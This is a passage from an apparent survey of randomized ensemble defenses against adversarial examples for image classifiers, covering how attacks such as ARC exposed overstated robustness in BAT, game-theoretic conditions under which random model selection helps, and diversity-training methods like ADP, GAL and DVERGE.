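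Part of the 13-point gain on CIFAR-10 came from the choice of baseline. The pair that scored 55% was compared with a version of the first network that scored 42%, but the pair contained a version that scored 46% by itself. A pair built on the 42% version scored 52%. The second network therefore added nine or ten points, which would still have been a large improvement.

The evaluation was careful by the standards of the time. Pinot and colleagues gave the attacker both networks and their probabilities, and computed the average over the two exactly. They ran PGD for 100 steps from three random starting points. The loss had settled by the end of each attack, and 200 steps did no better. Accuracy also fell to zero as they raised the perturbation budget, which they took as proof that the defense was not hiding useful gradients.

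None of these checks can detect an attack that has the wrong objective. More steps only bring the attack closer to the point of highest average loss, which in the example above fools neither model. Raising the budget doesn't reveal the problem either. With boundaries 0.8 away, a budget of 1.2 takes the diagonal attack to (0.85, 0.85), past both boundaries, so accuracy falls to zero and the attack passes this check. At the original budget of 1, the measured accuracy is still twice the true one.

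### How ARC broke it

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained their own BAT pairs and attacked them with both expected-loss PGD and ARC. A single adversarially trained ResNet-20, a small image network, had 45.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 8/255. The BAT pair had 61.1% accuracy under expected-loss PGD, an apparent gain of 15 points. Under ARC, its accuracy was 40.7%, five points lower than the single network's.

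Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the test with four other architectures and got the same pattern. The pair scored 9 to 12 points above the single network under expected-loss PGD and 3 to 6 points below it under ARC. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the single network scored 24.3% under PGD, while the pair scored 35.9% under expected-loss PGD and 19.5% under ARC. They also show three ImageNet photographs that both networks classified correctly after expected-loss PGD and incorrectly after ARC.

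The comparison with the single network isn't quite fair, because ARC is also slightly stronger than PGD against one network. The table gives the single network's accuracy under both attacks, in percent. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs. The budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Images | Single network, PGD | Single network, ARC | Pair, expected-loss PGD | Pair, ARC |
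|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6 | 49.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 42.4 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 18.4 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 21.0 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

When ARC attacks both, the pair is only about one or two points worse than the single network on three of the datasets, and three points better on SVHN. When the limit is on the total length of the change instead of on each pixel, the pair is three to six points worse on all four datasets. So the large gain from BAT was a measurement error, but the evidence that the pair is worse is less uniform than in the headline figures.

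Dbouk and Shanbhag had chosen the probabilities for each pair with expected-loss PGD, which put the probability of drawing the first network at about 90%. They then varied this probability and measured the accuracy under ARC. The defender did best by using the first network for every query. This is likely because an attacker can fool the second network on practically any image, so drawing it causes errors on images that the first network would have classified correctly. They say this result held in every case, although their SVHN figures with a per-pixel limit seem to be an exception.

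Searching more thoroughly did not make the old test's attack stronger. For the ResNet-20 pair on CIFAR-10, starting expected-loss PGD from a random point raised the measured accuracy from 61.1% to 62.8%, and ten random restarts raised it to 63.0%. Restarts normally make an attack stronger because the tester keeps the best result, but here the tester kept the result with the highest average loss. That result may fool fewer networks than one with a lower loss, as in the example with two boundaries. Keeping the restart with the lowest accuracy would at least have avoided this problem.

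A simpler check would also have revealed the problem. An attack made for the first network alone reduces that network's accuracy to 45.7%. If the system draws that network 90% of the time, the pair's accuracy is 0.9 × 45.7 + 0.1 × 100, or about 51%, even if the second network classifies every image correctly. That is about ten points lower than under the attack designed for the pair. Dbouk and Shanbhag confirmed that when the defender drew the first network at least 80% of the time, attacking only that network worked better than any of the averaged attacks they tried, though ARC worked better still.

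BAT may be an especially bad case for averaging because it trains the second network on images changed to fool the first. Images of dogs probably all get a similar kind of change, and Ilyas and colleagues showed that a network can learn from such small changes. If the second network learns to treat that kind of change as a sign of a dog, a change that raises the first network's loss will lower the second's, and their gradients will partly cancel. This would explain why the old test was so far off, but Dbouk and Shanbhag did not measure the angle between the two gradients.

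Their results for more similar networks fit this explanation. They adversarially trained eight ResNet-20 networks separately and drew each with equal probability. Expected-loss PGD and ARC gave fairly close results for this pool. Under both attacks, accuracy rose as the pool grew, although eight networks gained less than three points over one. The gap between the attacks was again large for some pools whose training had encouraged the networks to differ, so averaging seems to mislead most for the pools that look most diverse.

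### Averaging something other than the loss

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, broke BAT independently, and they did it with an averaged attack. Pinot and colleagues had mainly averaged the networks' logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each category before turning them into probabilities. Two networks can have logits on quite different scales, so the one with larger numbers can dominate the average. Zhang and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead and used PGD to maximize

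−log Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(y | x + δ),

where pᵢ is the probability that network i gives to the correct label.

Lowering the average probability of the correct label is closer to the attacker's real goal than raising the average loss. Once a network is clearly wrong, its probability for the correct label is near zero and can hardly fall further, so it contributes little to the gradient and the attack can concentrate on the other network. With the average loss, the attack gains just as much from making a wrong network more wrong as from fooling the other one.

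They tested a BAT pair of nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.1 |
| PGD on the averaged logits | 60.7 |
| Adversarial examples made for the first network | 54.6 |
| PGD on the averaged probabilities | 37.4 |

A single adversarially trained network of the same design scored 45.1% under PGD. Comparing the pair's ARC score with this result is fairer than comparing it with the pair's own PGD score, because ARC is the same as ordinary PGD for a pool of one network. Under the same kind of attack, the pair therefore scored nearly eight points lower than the single network. The warning sign appears again in the table, where an attack that ignored the second network did more damage than the one designed for the pair.

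Dbouk and Shanbhag found little difference between averaging the losses and averaging the logits. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that much depends on what the attacker averages, although Dbouk and Shanbhag's account makes averaging itself look like the mistake. Averaging probabilities isn't guaranteed to work either. In the example with boundaries 0.8 away, an attack that starts from the original input would still move along the diagonal, because the two models are exactly symmetrical.

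A warning about averaged attacks had appeared a year before BAT. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, point out that a member the attacker has already fooled still pulls on the gradient of an averaged classifier, and that fooling the averaged classifier doesn't mean fooling its members. Their attack lowers a different loss, which for a linear classifier with labels of +1 and −1 is

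max{y(w · (x + δ) + b), 0}.

This loss is zero once the classifier is wrong, so the attack ignores members it has already fooled and works on the rest. They prove that if some allowed perturbation fools every member of a linear pool, PGD on the weighted sum of these losses gets as close as desired to the best possible value. ARC's theorem instead guarantees that at least one member will be fooled. Pinot and colleagues cited the paper for its use of game theory but tested BAT with averaged logits and losses.

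Perdomo and Singer's experiments include a rare case in which the true robust accuracy is known. They trained five linear classifiers to tell apart the digits 0, 1 and 2, and blanked out a random 75% of the pixels for each one to make the classifiers differ. With five classifiers and three labels, there are only 3⁵, or 243, possible combinations of answers, and they could compute exactly the smallest change that produces each one.

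On 100 images that all five classifiers had classified correctly, the best attack made for a single classifier reduced average accuracy to 80%, which means it fooled only that classifier. An attack on the averaged classifier reduced it to 31.4%, and the best possible perturbation for each image reduced it to 12%. For a defender who picks each classifier with equal probability, testing with the averaged attack therefore overstated robust accuracy by 19 points, even though that attack was far stronger than any made for a single classifier.

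They also attacked five ImageNet networks. An attack on the averaged logits reduced average accuracy to 26.2%, while PGD with the new loss reduced it to 16.2%. Some of this gap may be because they ran the new attack for 40 steps and the other for only about five. On the linear pool, their practical attack left 34.6% accuracy, slightly more than the attack on the averaged classifier did, although they had designed it to lower the accuracy of the pool's most robust member rather than the average.

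The exact method becomes impractical for larger pools. For two-way classifiers, the number of combinations doubles with each new member, so ten members give 1,024 combinations and thirty give more than a billion. Finding the best attack on a large linear pool is hard because choosing a direction that satisfies as many linear conditions as possible is a well-known NP-hard problem, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Perdomo and Singer also state that finding the best attack is NP-hard, but their proof concerns a slightly different task, finding a perturbation that causes one exact error rate. In the pools the proof uses, the worst perturbation is easy to find. For deep networks, nobody can compute the exact answer even for a single combination, so every published accuracy remains an upper limit.

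### Attacks since ARC

Later work found similar failures in other tests. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, report that the leading attacks of the time could not reliably evaluate ensembles trained to limit how well attacks transfer between their models. Their attack varies the weight it gives each model.

AutoAttack, a widely used package of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack, can also make a defense look far more robust than it is. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov and colleagues (2025) added a small trainable network in front of adversarially trained classifiers and combined them into a randomized ensemble. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.8% under the full AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack adapted to the defense, both at a budget of 8/255. The 90.8% was suspicious in itself, since the adversarially trained networks in the BAT experiments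 scored only about 42% to 52% at that budget. Boytsov and colleagues built the ensemble to expose the weakness in AutoAttack, not as a serious defense.

The most direct successor to ARC is the *Lattice Climber Attack* of Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025). They analyze the geometry of attacking a random pool, define two properties that a good attack should have (effectiveness and maximality), and show that no earlier attack has both. In the example with boundaries 0.6 away, ARC stopped at a perturbation that fools one model, although another within the budget fools both. The 40.7% that ARC measured for the BAT pair may therefore still be too high.

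## When is a random choice safer than the best single model?

Pinot and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a random mixture can beat any given deterministic classifier, and they designed BAT to put the proof into practice. ARC showed that BAT's measured gain wasn't real, but the theorem is still correct for a kind of attacker that the main tests of BAT did not use. Later work has established fairly precisely when a random draw helps against the usual kind of attacker.

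### An attacker who pays for each change

Pinot and colleagues treat a two-category task as a game. The defender picks a classifier, and the attacker can move each input by up to the budget. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. If the budget is the only limit on the attacker, the game can have a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every input as far as possible toward the classifier's boundary, even inputs that can't reach it, and the defender can't gain by moving the boundary.

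Pinot and colleagues considered that attacker unrealistic, so they added a cost. Their attacker tries to maximize

share of inputs misclassified − λ · penalty,

where λ is between 0 and 1. The penalty is either the share of inputs that the attacker changes or the average length of the changes.

With either penalty, the game has no equilibrium if neither side randomizes. The attacker changes only the inputs that can cross the boundary. Many of the inputs in a strip along the boundary then come from the other side, so the defender's best response is to swap the labels in that strip. But the new classifier has a different best attack, so the attacker switches to that attack.

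Their second theorem concerns a mixture of the original classifier and a second one, the defender's best response to the optimal attack on the first. If the penalty counts changed inputs, and the defender draws the first classifier with a probability α that is below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ, the attacker always does worse against the mixture than against the first classifier alone.

An example with λ = 0.3 and α = 0.8 shows where these conditions come from. Moving an input that is close to the first classifier's boundary across it fools that classifier but not the second, which has swapped labels there. The attacker gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 from this move against the first classifier alone, but only 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 against the mixture. The second classifier can be fooled on inputs slightly farther from the first classifier's boundary, but this brings the attacker only 0.2, less than the 0.3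 penalty for moving an input. The attacker leaves those inputs alone, much as Biggio and colleagues' spammer gave up on a rewrite that worked only half the time.

The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on the penalty λ. Since α must be above 1 − λ, the defender can use the second classifier less than a fraction λ of the time, and the gain on each input is also less than λ. The guaranteed gain shrinks as the penalty does. At λ = 0, no value of α meets the conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply. This includes PGD tests, which don't penalize changes within the budget.

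Pinot and colleagues also give a small example with points scattered on either side of a line. Attacks on the best ordinary classifier succeed on 8 points. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which stops 5 of these attacks but makes 4 new ones possible, leaving 7. The even mixture lowers the average to 6.5, because two of the original attacks always work, while six others and three new ones work half the time (2 + 3 + 1.5). But the example compares the mixture with only one adversarially trained classifier, and many other boundaries are possible.

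### An attacker who can also randomize

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) dropped the penalty and let both sides randomize. In their introductory example, inputs lie on a line. Half are negative and sit at 0. The other half are positive, split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. There are two classifiers, one that answers "positive" to the left of −½ and one that answers "positive" to the right of ½.

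Each classifier is wrong on a quarter of the inputs without an attack and on all inputs under attack. The attacker moves the positive inputs to 0, which both classifiers label negative, and moves the negative inputs to whichever side the classifier labels positive. If the defender picks one of the two classifiers with equal probability, the attacker has to guess which way to move the negative inputs and is right half the time, so the adversarial risk falls from 1 to ¾.

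If the attacker always moved the negative inputs to the right, the defender could switch permanently to the left-hand classifier and reduce the risk to ½. To prevent this, the attacker can flip a coin for each input. Neither side can then improve by changing only its own strategy, so the pair of strategies is a mixed Nash equilibrium.

Meunier and colleagues prove that the lowest risk a randomizing defender can guarantee equals the highest risk a randomizing attacker can force without knowing which classifier the defender will use. The proof requires a bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition. Counting an ordinary neural network's errors is one such loss. The game between them therefore has equilibria as close to exact as desired, and an exact one if the pool of classifiers is finite.

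At equilibrium, the defender's best choice may still be to use one model for every query. Meunier and colleagues left open when randomizing is strictly better. In their simulation with ten linear classifiers, the best mixture beat the best single classifier once the budget exceeded 2. On CIFAR-10, their trained mixtures of networks beat one adversarially trained network by a little over one percentage point. This gain is weak evidence because they measured it with an attack on an averaged loss, the kind of test that overstated BAT's accuracy by about 20 points.

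### The exact condition for two models

Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out when a random choice is safer against an attacker who has a fixed budget and faces no other penalty. With two models, every input falls into one of five cases. The table lists them with made-up shares of the inputs, which give the first model an adversarial risk of 0.50 and the second 0.54. The third column is the probability of an error if the defender draws the models with probabilities α₁ and α₂.

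| What the attacker can do | Share of inputs | Probability of an error | Added to the risk by an even draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool either model, but not both with one perturbation | 0.10 | The larger of α₁ and α₂ | 0.05 |
| Fool both with one perturbation | 0.34 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Fool only the first model | 0.06 | α₁ | 0.03 |
| Fool only the second model | 0.10 | α₂ | 0.05 |
| Fool neither | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

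The even draw has a risk of 0.47, which is lower than either model's. This is possible only because of the first row, where either model used alone is certain to err but an even draw is right half the time. In every other row, the even draw's risk is the average of the two models' risks.

The theorem says that switching beats the better model exactly when the share of inputs in the first row is greater than the difference between the two risks. Here 0.10 is greater than 0.04. The best draw is then an even one, with a risk of

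½ · (η₁ + η₂ − p),

where η₁ and η₂ are the two risks and p is the share in the first row. This gives ½ · (0.50 + 0.54 − 0.10) = 0.47. If p were only 0.02, the even draw would have a risk of 0.51, and the defender should use the first model for every query.

The best draw either always uses the better model or splits evenly between the two; it is never, say, 70% to 30%. Suppose the defender starts with the first model alone and moves a little probability to the second. This lowers the error in the first row at a rate of p and raises the error in the rest at a rate of η₂ − η₁. If p is larger than η₂ − η₁, the move helps, and it keeps helping at the same rate until the draw is even. After that, the attacker switches to fooling the second model in the first row, and moving further only does harm. Vorobeychik and Li had found the same pattern for an attacker who copies the classifier.

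The proof holds for any type of model and any kind of attack budget. But to use the theorem, a defender has to estimate p, and transfer rates can't tell the first row from the second, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with altered digits.

### Pools of any size

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extended the condition to any number of models. For each input, they compare two probabilities. One is the chance of drawing a member that the attacker could fool with some perturbation or other. The other is the highest chance of an error that the attacker can get with a single perturbation. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after the game in which one player wins by guessing which side of a coin the other has chosen. They prove that

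risk of the pool = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap,

where the average over members uses the drawing probabilities. In the example with two models, this is 0.52 − 0.05 = 0.47. A pool beats its best member exactly when the average gap is larger than the amount by which the members' average risk exceeds the best member's. Adding a weak model therefore raises the gap that the pool needs.

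The gap can be zero no matter how many models the pool has. If the models' boundaries are parallel, a perturbation that crosses the farther boundary also crosses the nearer one, so it fools both models. Biggio and colleagues' lenient and strict spam filters are an example, since any message that passes the strict filter also passes the lenient one.

At the other extreme, a random choice can be perfectly safe even when the attacker can fool every model in the pool. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues imagine one input at the center of a circle whose radius is the attacker's budget. Each classifier in the pool has a straight boundary that just touches the circle, and the pool has one classifier for every direction. The attacker can fool any classifier by moving the input to the point where its boundary touches the circle, so each one alone has a risk of 1. But that point fools no other classifier,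 so a random draw from the whole pool has a risk of 0. The advantage remains if the attacker is slightly stronger. In two dimensions, an attacker with a 10% larger budget can fool only about 14% of the pool with one perturbation.

Real networks are much closer to the first extreme. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained five ResNet-20 networks for CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Each was about 42% accurate under a version of the ARC attack, and choosing among the five with equal probability gave 45.8% accuracy. By the formula, the average gap was about 3.7 percentage points. The true gap may be smaller, because any joint perturbation the attack missed would inflate this estimate.

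For three models, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the defender needs to compare only ten ways of setting the probability of using each model. The defender can always use the same model (three options), choose evenly between two models (three options), choose evenly among all three (one option), or use one model half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time (three options).

Such an uneven draw is best when two models share a weakness. Suppose that on half the inputs the attacker can fool either model A or both B and C, but not all three. On the other half, A is safe, and the attacker can fool B or C but not both. Used alone, A has a risk of 0.5, and B and C each have a risk of 1. An even draw among the three also has a risk of 0.5, because B or C is drawn two-thirds of the time and the attacker can fool both at once on the first half of the inputs. Drawing A half the time and the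 others a quarter each lowers the risk to 0.375, so adding B and C makes the pool safer than A alone, even though the attacker can fool each of them on every input.

The number of possible draws grows too fast to check for larger pools, but the search has no false solutions to get stuck in. On each input, the attacker picks whichever group of models adds up to the highest drawing probability. The risk is therefore a maximum of straight-line functions, averaged over inputs, and any draw that can't be improved by a small change is the best overall. Dbouk and Shanbhag's algorithm starts with an even draw and repeats three steps:

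1. Attack every training image, given the current probabilities.
2. Count how often each member was wrong.
3. Lower the probabilities of the members that were wrong most often, by smaller amounts each time.

This method makes new attacks after every adjustment to the probabilities and keeps the best probabilities found, whereas MTDeep calculated its probabilities from a fixed table of attacks. The method's result approaches the true optimum if the attack always finds the worst perturbation, but nobody can guarantee that for deep networks.

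The probability of drawing each network can still matter. One of their pools had five networks trained by Zhang and colleagues' boosting method, which is meant for averaged ensembles. Under attack by itself, the fifth network scored 33.4%, while the others scored 39% to 46%. The algorithm stopped using it and drew evenly among the other four, which raised the pool's accuracy from 48.1% to 48.9%.

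### How good or bad can a pool be?

Dbouk and Shanbhag also give limits that depend only on the members' individual risks. With the risks sorted in rising order, η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M, the pool's risk is always between

min over k of η_k/k and η_M.

The lower limit describes the ideal case, in which no perturbation fools more than one model. An even draw among the k best models then divides the error by k, but each added model may be weaker than the last. The limit is the smallest value, over all k, of the kth-lowest risk divided by k. For risks of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.60, these values are 0.50, 0.27 and 0.20, so no draw can bring the risk below 0.20. A fourth model would lower this limit only if its own risk were below 0.80. A model with a risk of 0.90, for example, would give 0.225.

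Random mixtures usually fall far short of this limit. Five networks with risks of about 0.58 could in theory have a combined risk of 0.116, or a robust accuracy of 88%. The five ResNet-20 networks together reached 45.8%, so most of the perturbations that fool one of them must fool others too.

A random draw from a pool of models is never worse than the pool's worst member. An attacker who must use one perturbation against the whole pool can't damage any member more than an attacker who tailors a perturbation to that member. The pool's risk is therefore at most the average of its members' risks, which can't exceed the highest of them. If all the members are about equally robust, drawing among them at random can be only slightly worse than using the best one.

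An averaged ensemble has no such guarantee. Dbouk and Shanbhag's counterexample has two points, (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), both in the positive category. The first model's score is the sum of the two coordinates, the second model's is the first coordinate minus the second, and a positive score means a positive answer. The first model scores the points at 1 and −3, so it gets only the first point right. The second model scores them at −3 and 1, so it gets only the second point right. An attacker with a budget below about 0.7 can't change either correct answer. If the points are equally common, each model has a risk of ½, and so does any random draw between them. But the averaged ensemble adds the scores, gets −2 for both points and is always wrong.

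The averaged ensemble fails here even without an attack, because each model is more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that the example shows only that robust members don't guarantee a robust average, not that averaging is inherently more vulnerable.

### BAT's reported accuracy was impossible

Besides these general limits, the proof contains one for any particular choice of drawing probabilities. For two models with η₁ ≤ η₂, it is

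risk ≥ η₁ · max(α₁, α₂) + (η₂ − η₁) · α₂.

This is enough to check BAT without running a new attack. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's CIFAR-10 pair, the first network had a risk of 0.543 and received 90% of the queries, while the second had a risk of about 1.

On the 54.3% of images where the attacker can fool the first network, doing so makes the pair wrong at least 90% of the time. On the other 45.7%, the attacker can still fool the second network, which makes the pair wrong at least 10% of the time. The risk is therefore at least

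0.543 × 0.9 + 0.457 × 0.1 = 0.534,

and the robust accuracy can't be higher than 46.6%. Expected-loss PGD had measured 61.1%. A stronger attack on the first network would only lower the limit further.

Pinot and colleagues' published results fail the same check. They reported 42% accuracy for a single adversarially trained network and 55% for a pair that used its first network 80% of the time. If the attacker could fool the second network on every image, a first network with 42% accuracy would limit the pair to 45.2%. A first network four points more accurate would raise that limit only to 47.6%.

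Other drawing probabilities could not have made the claim true. With risks of 0.543 and 1, the general lower limit on risk is 0.50, so no draw from this pair can be more than 50% accurate under attack. It could reach 50% only with an even draw and two networks that no single perturbation ever fools together. Dbouk and Shanbhag also write that BAT has too few networks for its weak members to help at all, which isn't quite right for these figures. Two networks are just enough when the first one's risk is above 0.50, but here they can gain at most about four points.

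The 90% figure was itself a sign that the attack was missing perturbations. With two models, the best strategy is either to draw each with equal probability or to always use the same one. Any other split can at most tie with these, so a test that finds a unique optimum at 90% to 10% must be using an attack that misses perturbations. This check requires no theory about gradients and almost no extra work, because anyone who tunes the drawing probabilities already has the numbers.

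### A deterministic rule that does as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compared the random draw with the individual models in its pool and with deterministic classifiers built from those models. For two-category tasks, they proved that one of these classifiers always does at least as well as the random draw.

With M equally likely members, the rule is a vote that predicts "positive" if at least k members do, where k is a fixed threshold. If the probabilities are unequal, the vote is weighted. For a positive input, the worst perturbation at every threshold is the one that leaves the fewest members predicting "positive". If it leaves 3 out of 10, a random draw is wrong 70% of the time. The vote is right for thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 and wrong for the other seven, which is also 70%. The same holds for negative inputs. The random draw's risk is therefore the average of the risks of the ten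 votes, so at least one vote is at least as good as the random draw.

With two members, there are only two such rules. One outputs "positive" if either member does, and the other only if both do. The table gives the adversarial risks for two examples. The first is Meunier and colleagues' line. The second, from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, has one positive point at (0, 1), which accounts for half the inputs, and three negative points at (−2.7, 1.1), (2.7, 1.1) and (0, −2), which account for a sixth each. The attacker can move an input by a distance of at most 1.

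| Example | Best member | Even draw | "Positive" if either says so | "Positive" only if both say so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a line | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Points in a plane | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the second example, the lowest risk of any classifier with a straight boundary is 1/3. Two such classifiers achieve it, and choosing between them with equal probability lowers the risk to 1/4. But the risk falls to zero under a rule that answers "positive" only when both classifiers do. The positive region is then a wedge around the positive point, and all three negative points are far enough outside it. A single straight line can't bound a wedge, so this rule is a different type of classifier from those in the pool.

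In the first example, the better rule isn't a useful classifier, despite its low adversarial risk. It never answers "positive", because the two classifiers never both answer "positive" at the same point on the line. It is wrong on half the inputs with or without an attack, while the even draw is wrong on only a quarter of the unaltered inputs.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A random draw can beat every model in a fixed pool, and every model of the same type, while a more complex deterministic classifier does as well or better. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that randomizing gains nothing if the set of available models also contains, for any two of its members, one model that answers "positive" where either does and another that does so only where both do. The set of all conceivable classifiers meets this condition, which fits earlier proofs that some deterministic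 classifier is optimal for two categories. The set of networks that a developer can train at a given size may well not meet it.

The better rule takes more computation, since a vote may require running all M models on each query. A malware detector chooses between only two categories, so a company with enough computing power to run every model has no reason, on this measure, to pick one at random. It would still have to find the right voting threshold, which need not be a simple majority.

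A similar result holds for classifiers that add random noise to the input. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that, with two categories, a deterministic rule based on how often the noisy copies get each answer is at least as robust as answering from one noisy copy. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for removing the randomness from classifiers that add noise while keeping their performance.

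The comparison with votes covers only attackers who face no penalty for changes within the budget, so it doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues' theorem either. When there is a penalty, the attacker incurs all of it for a change that fools the random draw only some of the time, whereas a change that fools a deterministic vote works every time for the same penalty.

### More than two categories

The argument about thresholds fails when there are three or more categories, and a random classifier can then beat every deterministic one. For example, suppose three equally common inputs, each from a different category, lie at the corners of a triangle, and the attacker can move any two of them to a common point, but not all three. A deterministic classifier has to give that point one label, so at least one of the two inputs is unsafe. This is true of every pair, so the classifier can protect only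 one of the three inputs, and its risk is at least 2/3.

Wherever two inputs can meet, a random classifier can choose evenly between their two labels. Each input then gets the right label at least half the time, so the risk is 1/2. Two models are enough to do this if one picks A over B, B over C and C over A at the three meeting points, and the other picks the reverse. An attacker can fool either model on every input, yet choosing between them with equal probability is safer than using any deterministic classifier. This can't happen with only two labels, because two of the three inputs would share a label and wouldn't conflict.

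Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, study such conflicts for data made up of separate points. They translate the defender's task into set packing, a standard problem of choosing as many items as possible that don't conflict. From this they derive three conditions on the arrangement of the data that must all hold for randomizing to lower the best achievable risk. They also construct data for which randomizing lowers that risk considerably.

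These conflicts occur only when inputs from different categories are close together. Meunier and colleagues note that an optimal deterministic classifier always exists if the categories are far enough apart. At a budget of 8/255, two photographs can conflict only if they match to within 16 steps in every color value of every pixel, and photographs of different things almost never do. On ordinary image tasks, a pool's advantage must therefore come mainly from the limits of the models that developers can practically train or run.

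## Can models be trained to fail on different perturbations?

Picking a model at random for each query beats using the best single model only if many inputs have no perturbation that fools every model in the pool. Ordinary training rarely makes networks differ that much, so several research groups changed the training to make them differ more. Most of these groups wanted to improve ensembles that average their members' outputs, and their methods may help little when only one model answers each query.

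### Five ways to make members differ

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, leave each network's top answer alone and change the rest of its output. A network that gives "dog" a probability of 90% has to spread the other 10% over the wrong labels. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), rewards the networks for spreading it differently. It takes each network's probabilities for the wrong labels, scales them to a vector of length 1 and computes

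diversity = det(MᵀM),

where the columns of M are these vectors. The score is 0 if two networks spread their leftover probability in the same proportions. It is 1 if the vectors are all perpendicular, which means that no two networks give any probability to the same wrong label.

The developer trains all the networks together and subtracts α · H + β · log(diversity) from the sum of their losses. H is the entropy of the averaged output and is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. The entropy term is necessary because the diversity score ignores how much probability the wrong labels get. Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term, the best solution is to give the correct label all the probability, as in ordinary training.

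This suits an average better than a random draw. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that three networks each give "dog" 40%, and the other 60% goes to "cat" in the first, "horse" in the second and "bird" in the third. All three networks are wrong, so a random draw from them is wrong every time. Their average is 40% for "dog" and 20% for each of the others, so the averaged ensemble is right.

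Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, try to make the networks' loss gradients point in different directions. They add a penalty called the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

GAL = log Σₐ<ᵦ exp(cos θₐᵦ),

where θₐᵦ is the angle between the gradients of networks a and b, and the sum runs over all pairs. It is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine, so the most similar pairs count most.

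They claim protection only against an attacker who doesn't have the weights. In their tests, the attacker knew the architecture and the training data, trained five substitute networks and transferred attacks from those. With five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 0.03, the most effective attack left an ordinary ensemble 8.6% accurate and the GAL ensemble 50.0% accurate. At three times that budget, the GAL ensemble's accuracy was 11.7%. GAL training also lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

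*EMPIR* (2020) mixes networks of different numerical precision to combine the greater robustness expected of low-precision networks with the higher accuracy on clean images expected of full-precision ones. The CIFAR-10 version has one full-precision network, one with 4-bit weights and one with 2-bit weights, so each weight in the last can take only four values. The ensemble combines their answers by voting or averaging.

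*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) directly targets the fragile features that cause transfer. For example, the method alters a photograph of a dog, within the budget, until one of network A's hidden layers responds to it almost as it does to a photograph of a cat. The altered photograph still looks like a dog, but A will probably classify it as a cat. The other networks train on it with the label "dog", so they learn not to rely on the patterns that mislead A.

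Every network takes its turn as A. Network i therefore learns to lower

Σⱼ≠ᵢ ℓᵢ(x′ⱼ, yₛ),

where x′ⱼ is an image altered to mislead network j, and yₛ is the label of the image before the alteration. The networks first train on clean images, and the choice of hidden layer changes at random with each pass through the data. The computation is similar to that of adversarial training, but no network ever trains on attacks against itself. Each one can keep its own fragile features as long as the others don't share them, which helps accuracy on clean images. BAT's second network learned in much the same way from attacks on the first, while DVERGE does this in every direction.

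*TRS* adds a penalty for each pair of networks to their average loss. The penalty covers both similar gradients and a lack of smoothness.

| Method | What differs between the networks | How the ensemble answers |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | Probabilities for wrong labels | Average |
| GAL | Directions of the loss gradients | Combined outputs |
| EMPIR | Numerical precision | Vote or average |
| DVERGE | Fragile features | Average |
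| TRS | Directions of the gradients, with smoother losses | Average |

All five training methods are designed for ensembles that run every member on every input, but a defender could instead draw one of the networks at random.

### How the early ensembles failed

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defenses, including ADP and EMPIR, and greatly reduced the accuracy of all of them. The ADP ensemble had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 steps on the 255-step scale. They broke ADP with a more thorough attack that required no new theory.

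| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD as in the original tests | 48 |
| Steps three times as long | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three attempts per image | 7 |
| A second type of attack on the remaining images | 5 |
| Several attempts with the second attack | 0 |

The original test used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so an attack that started from the original image could reach the edge of the budget only if every step went in the same direction. The second type of attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary toward the original image.

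In the published results, ADP scored 30.4% at a budget of 0.02, while a leading adversarially trained network scored 27.8%. This was a reason for doubt, because Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues thought it unlikely that a diversity penalty could really beat adversarial training.

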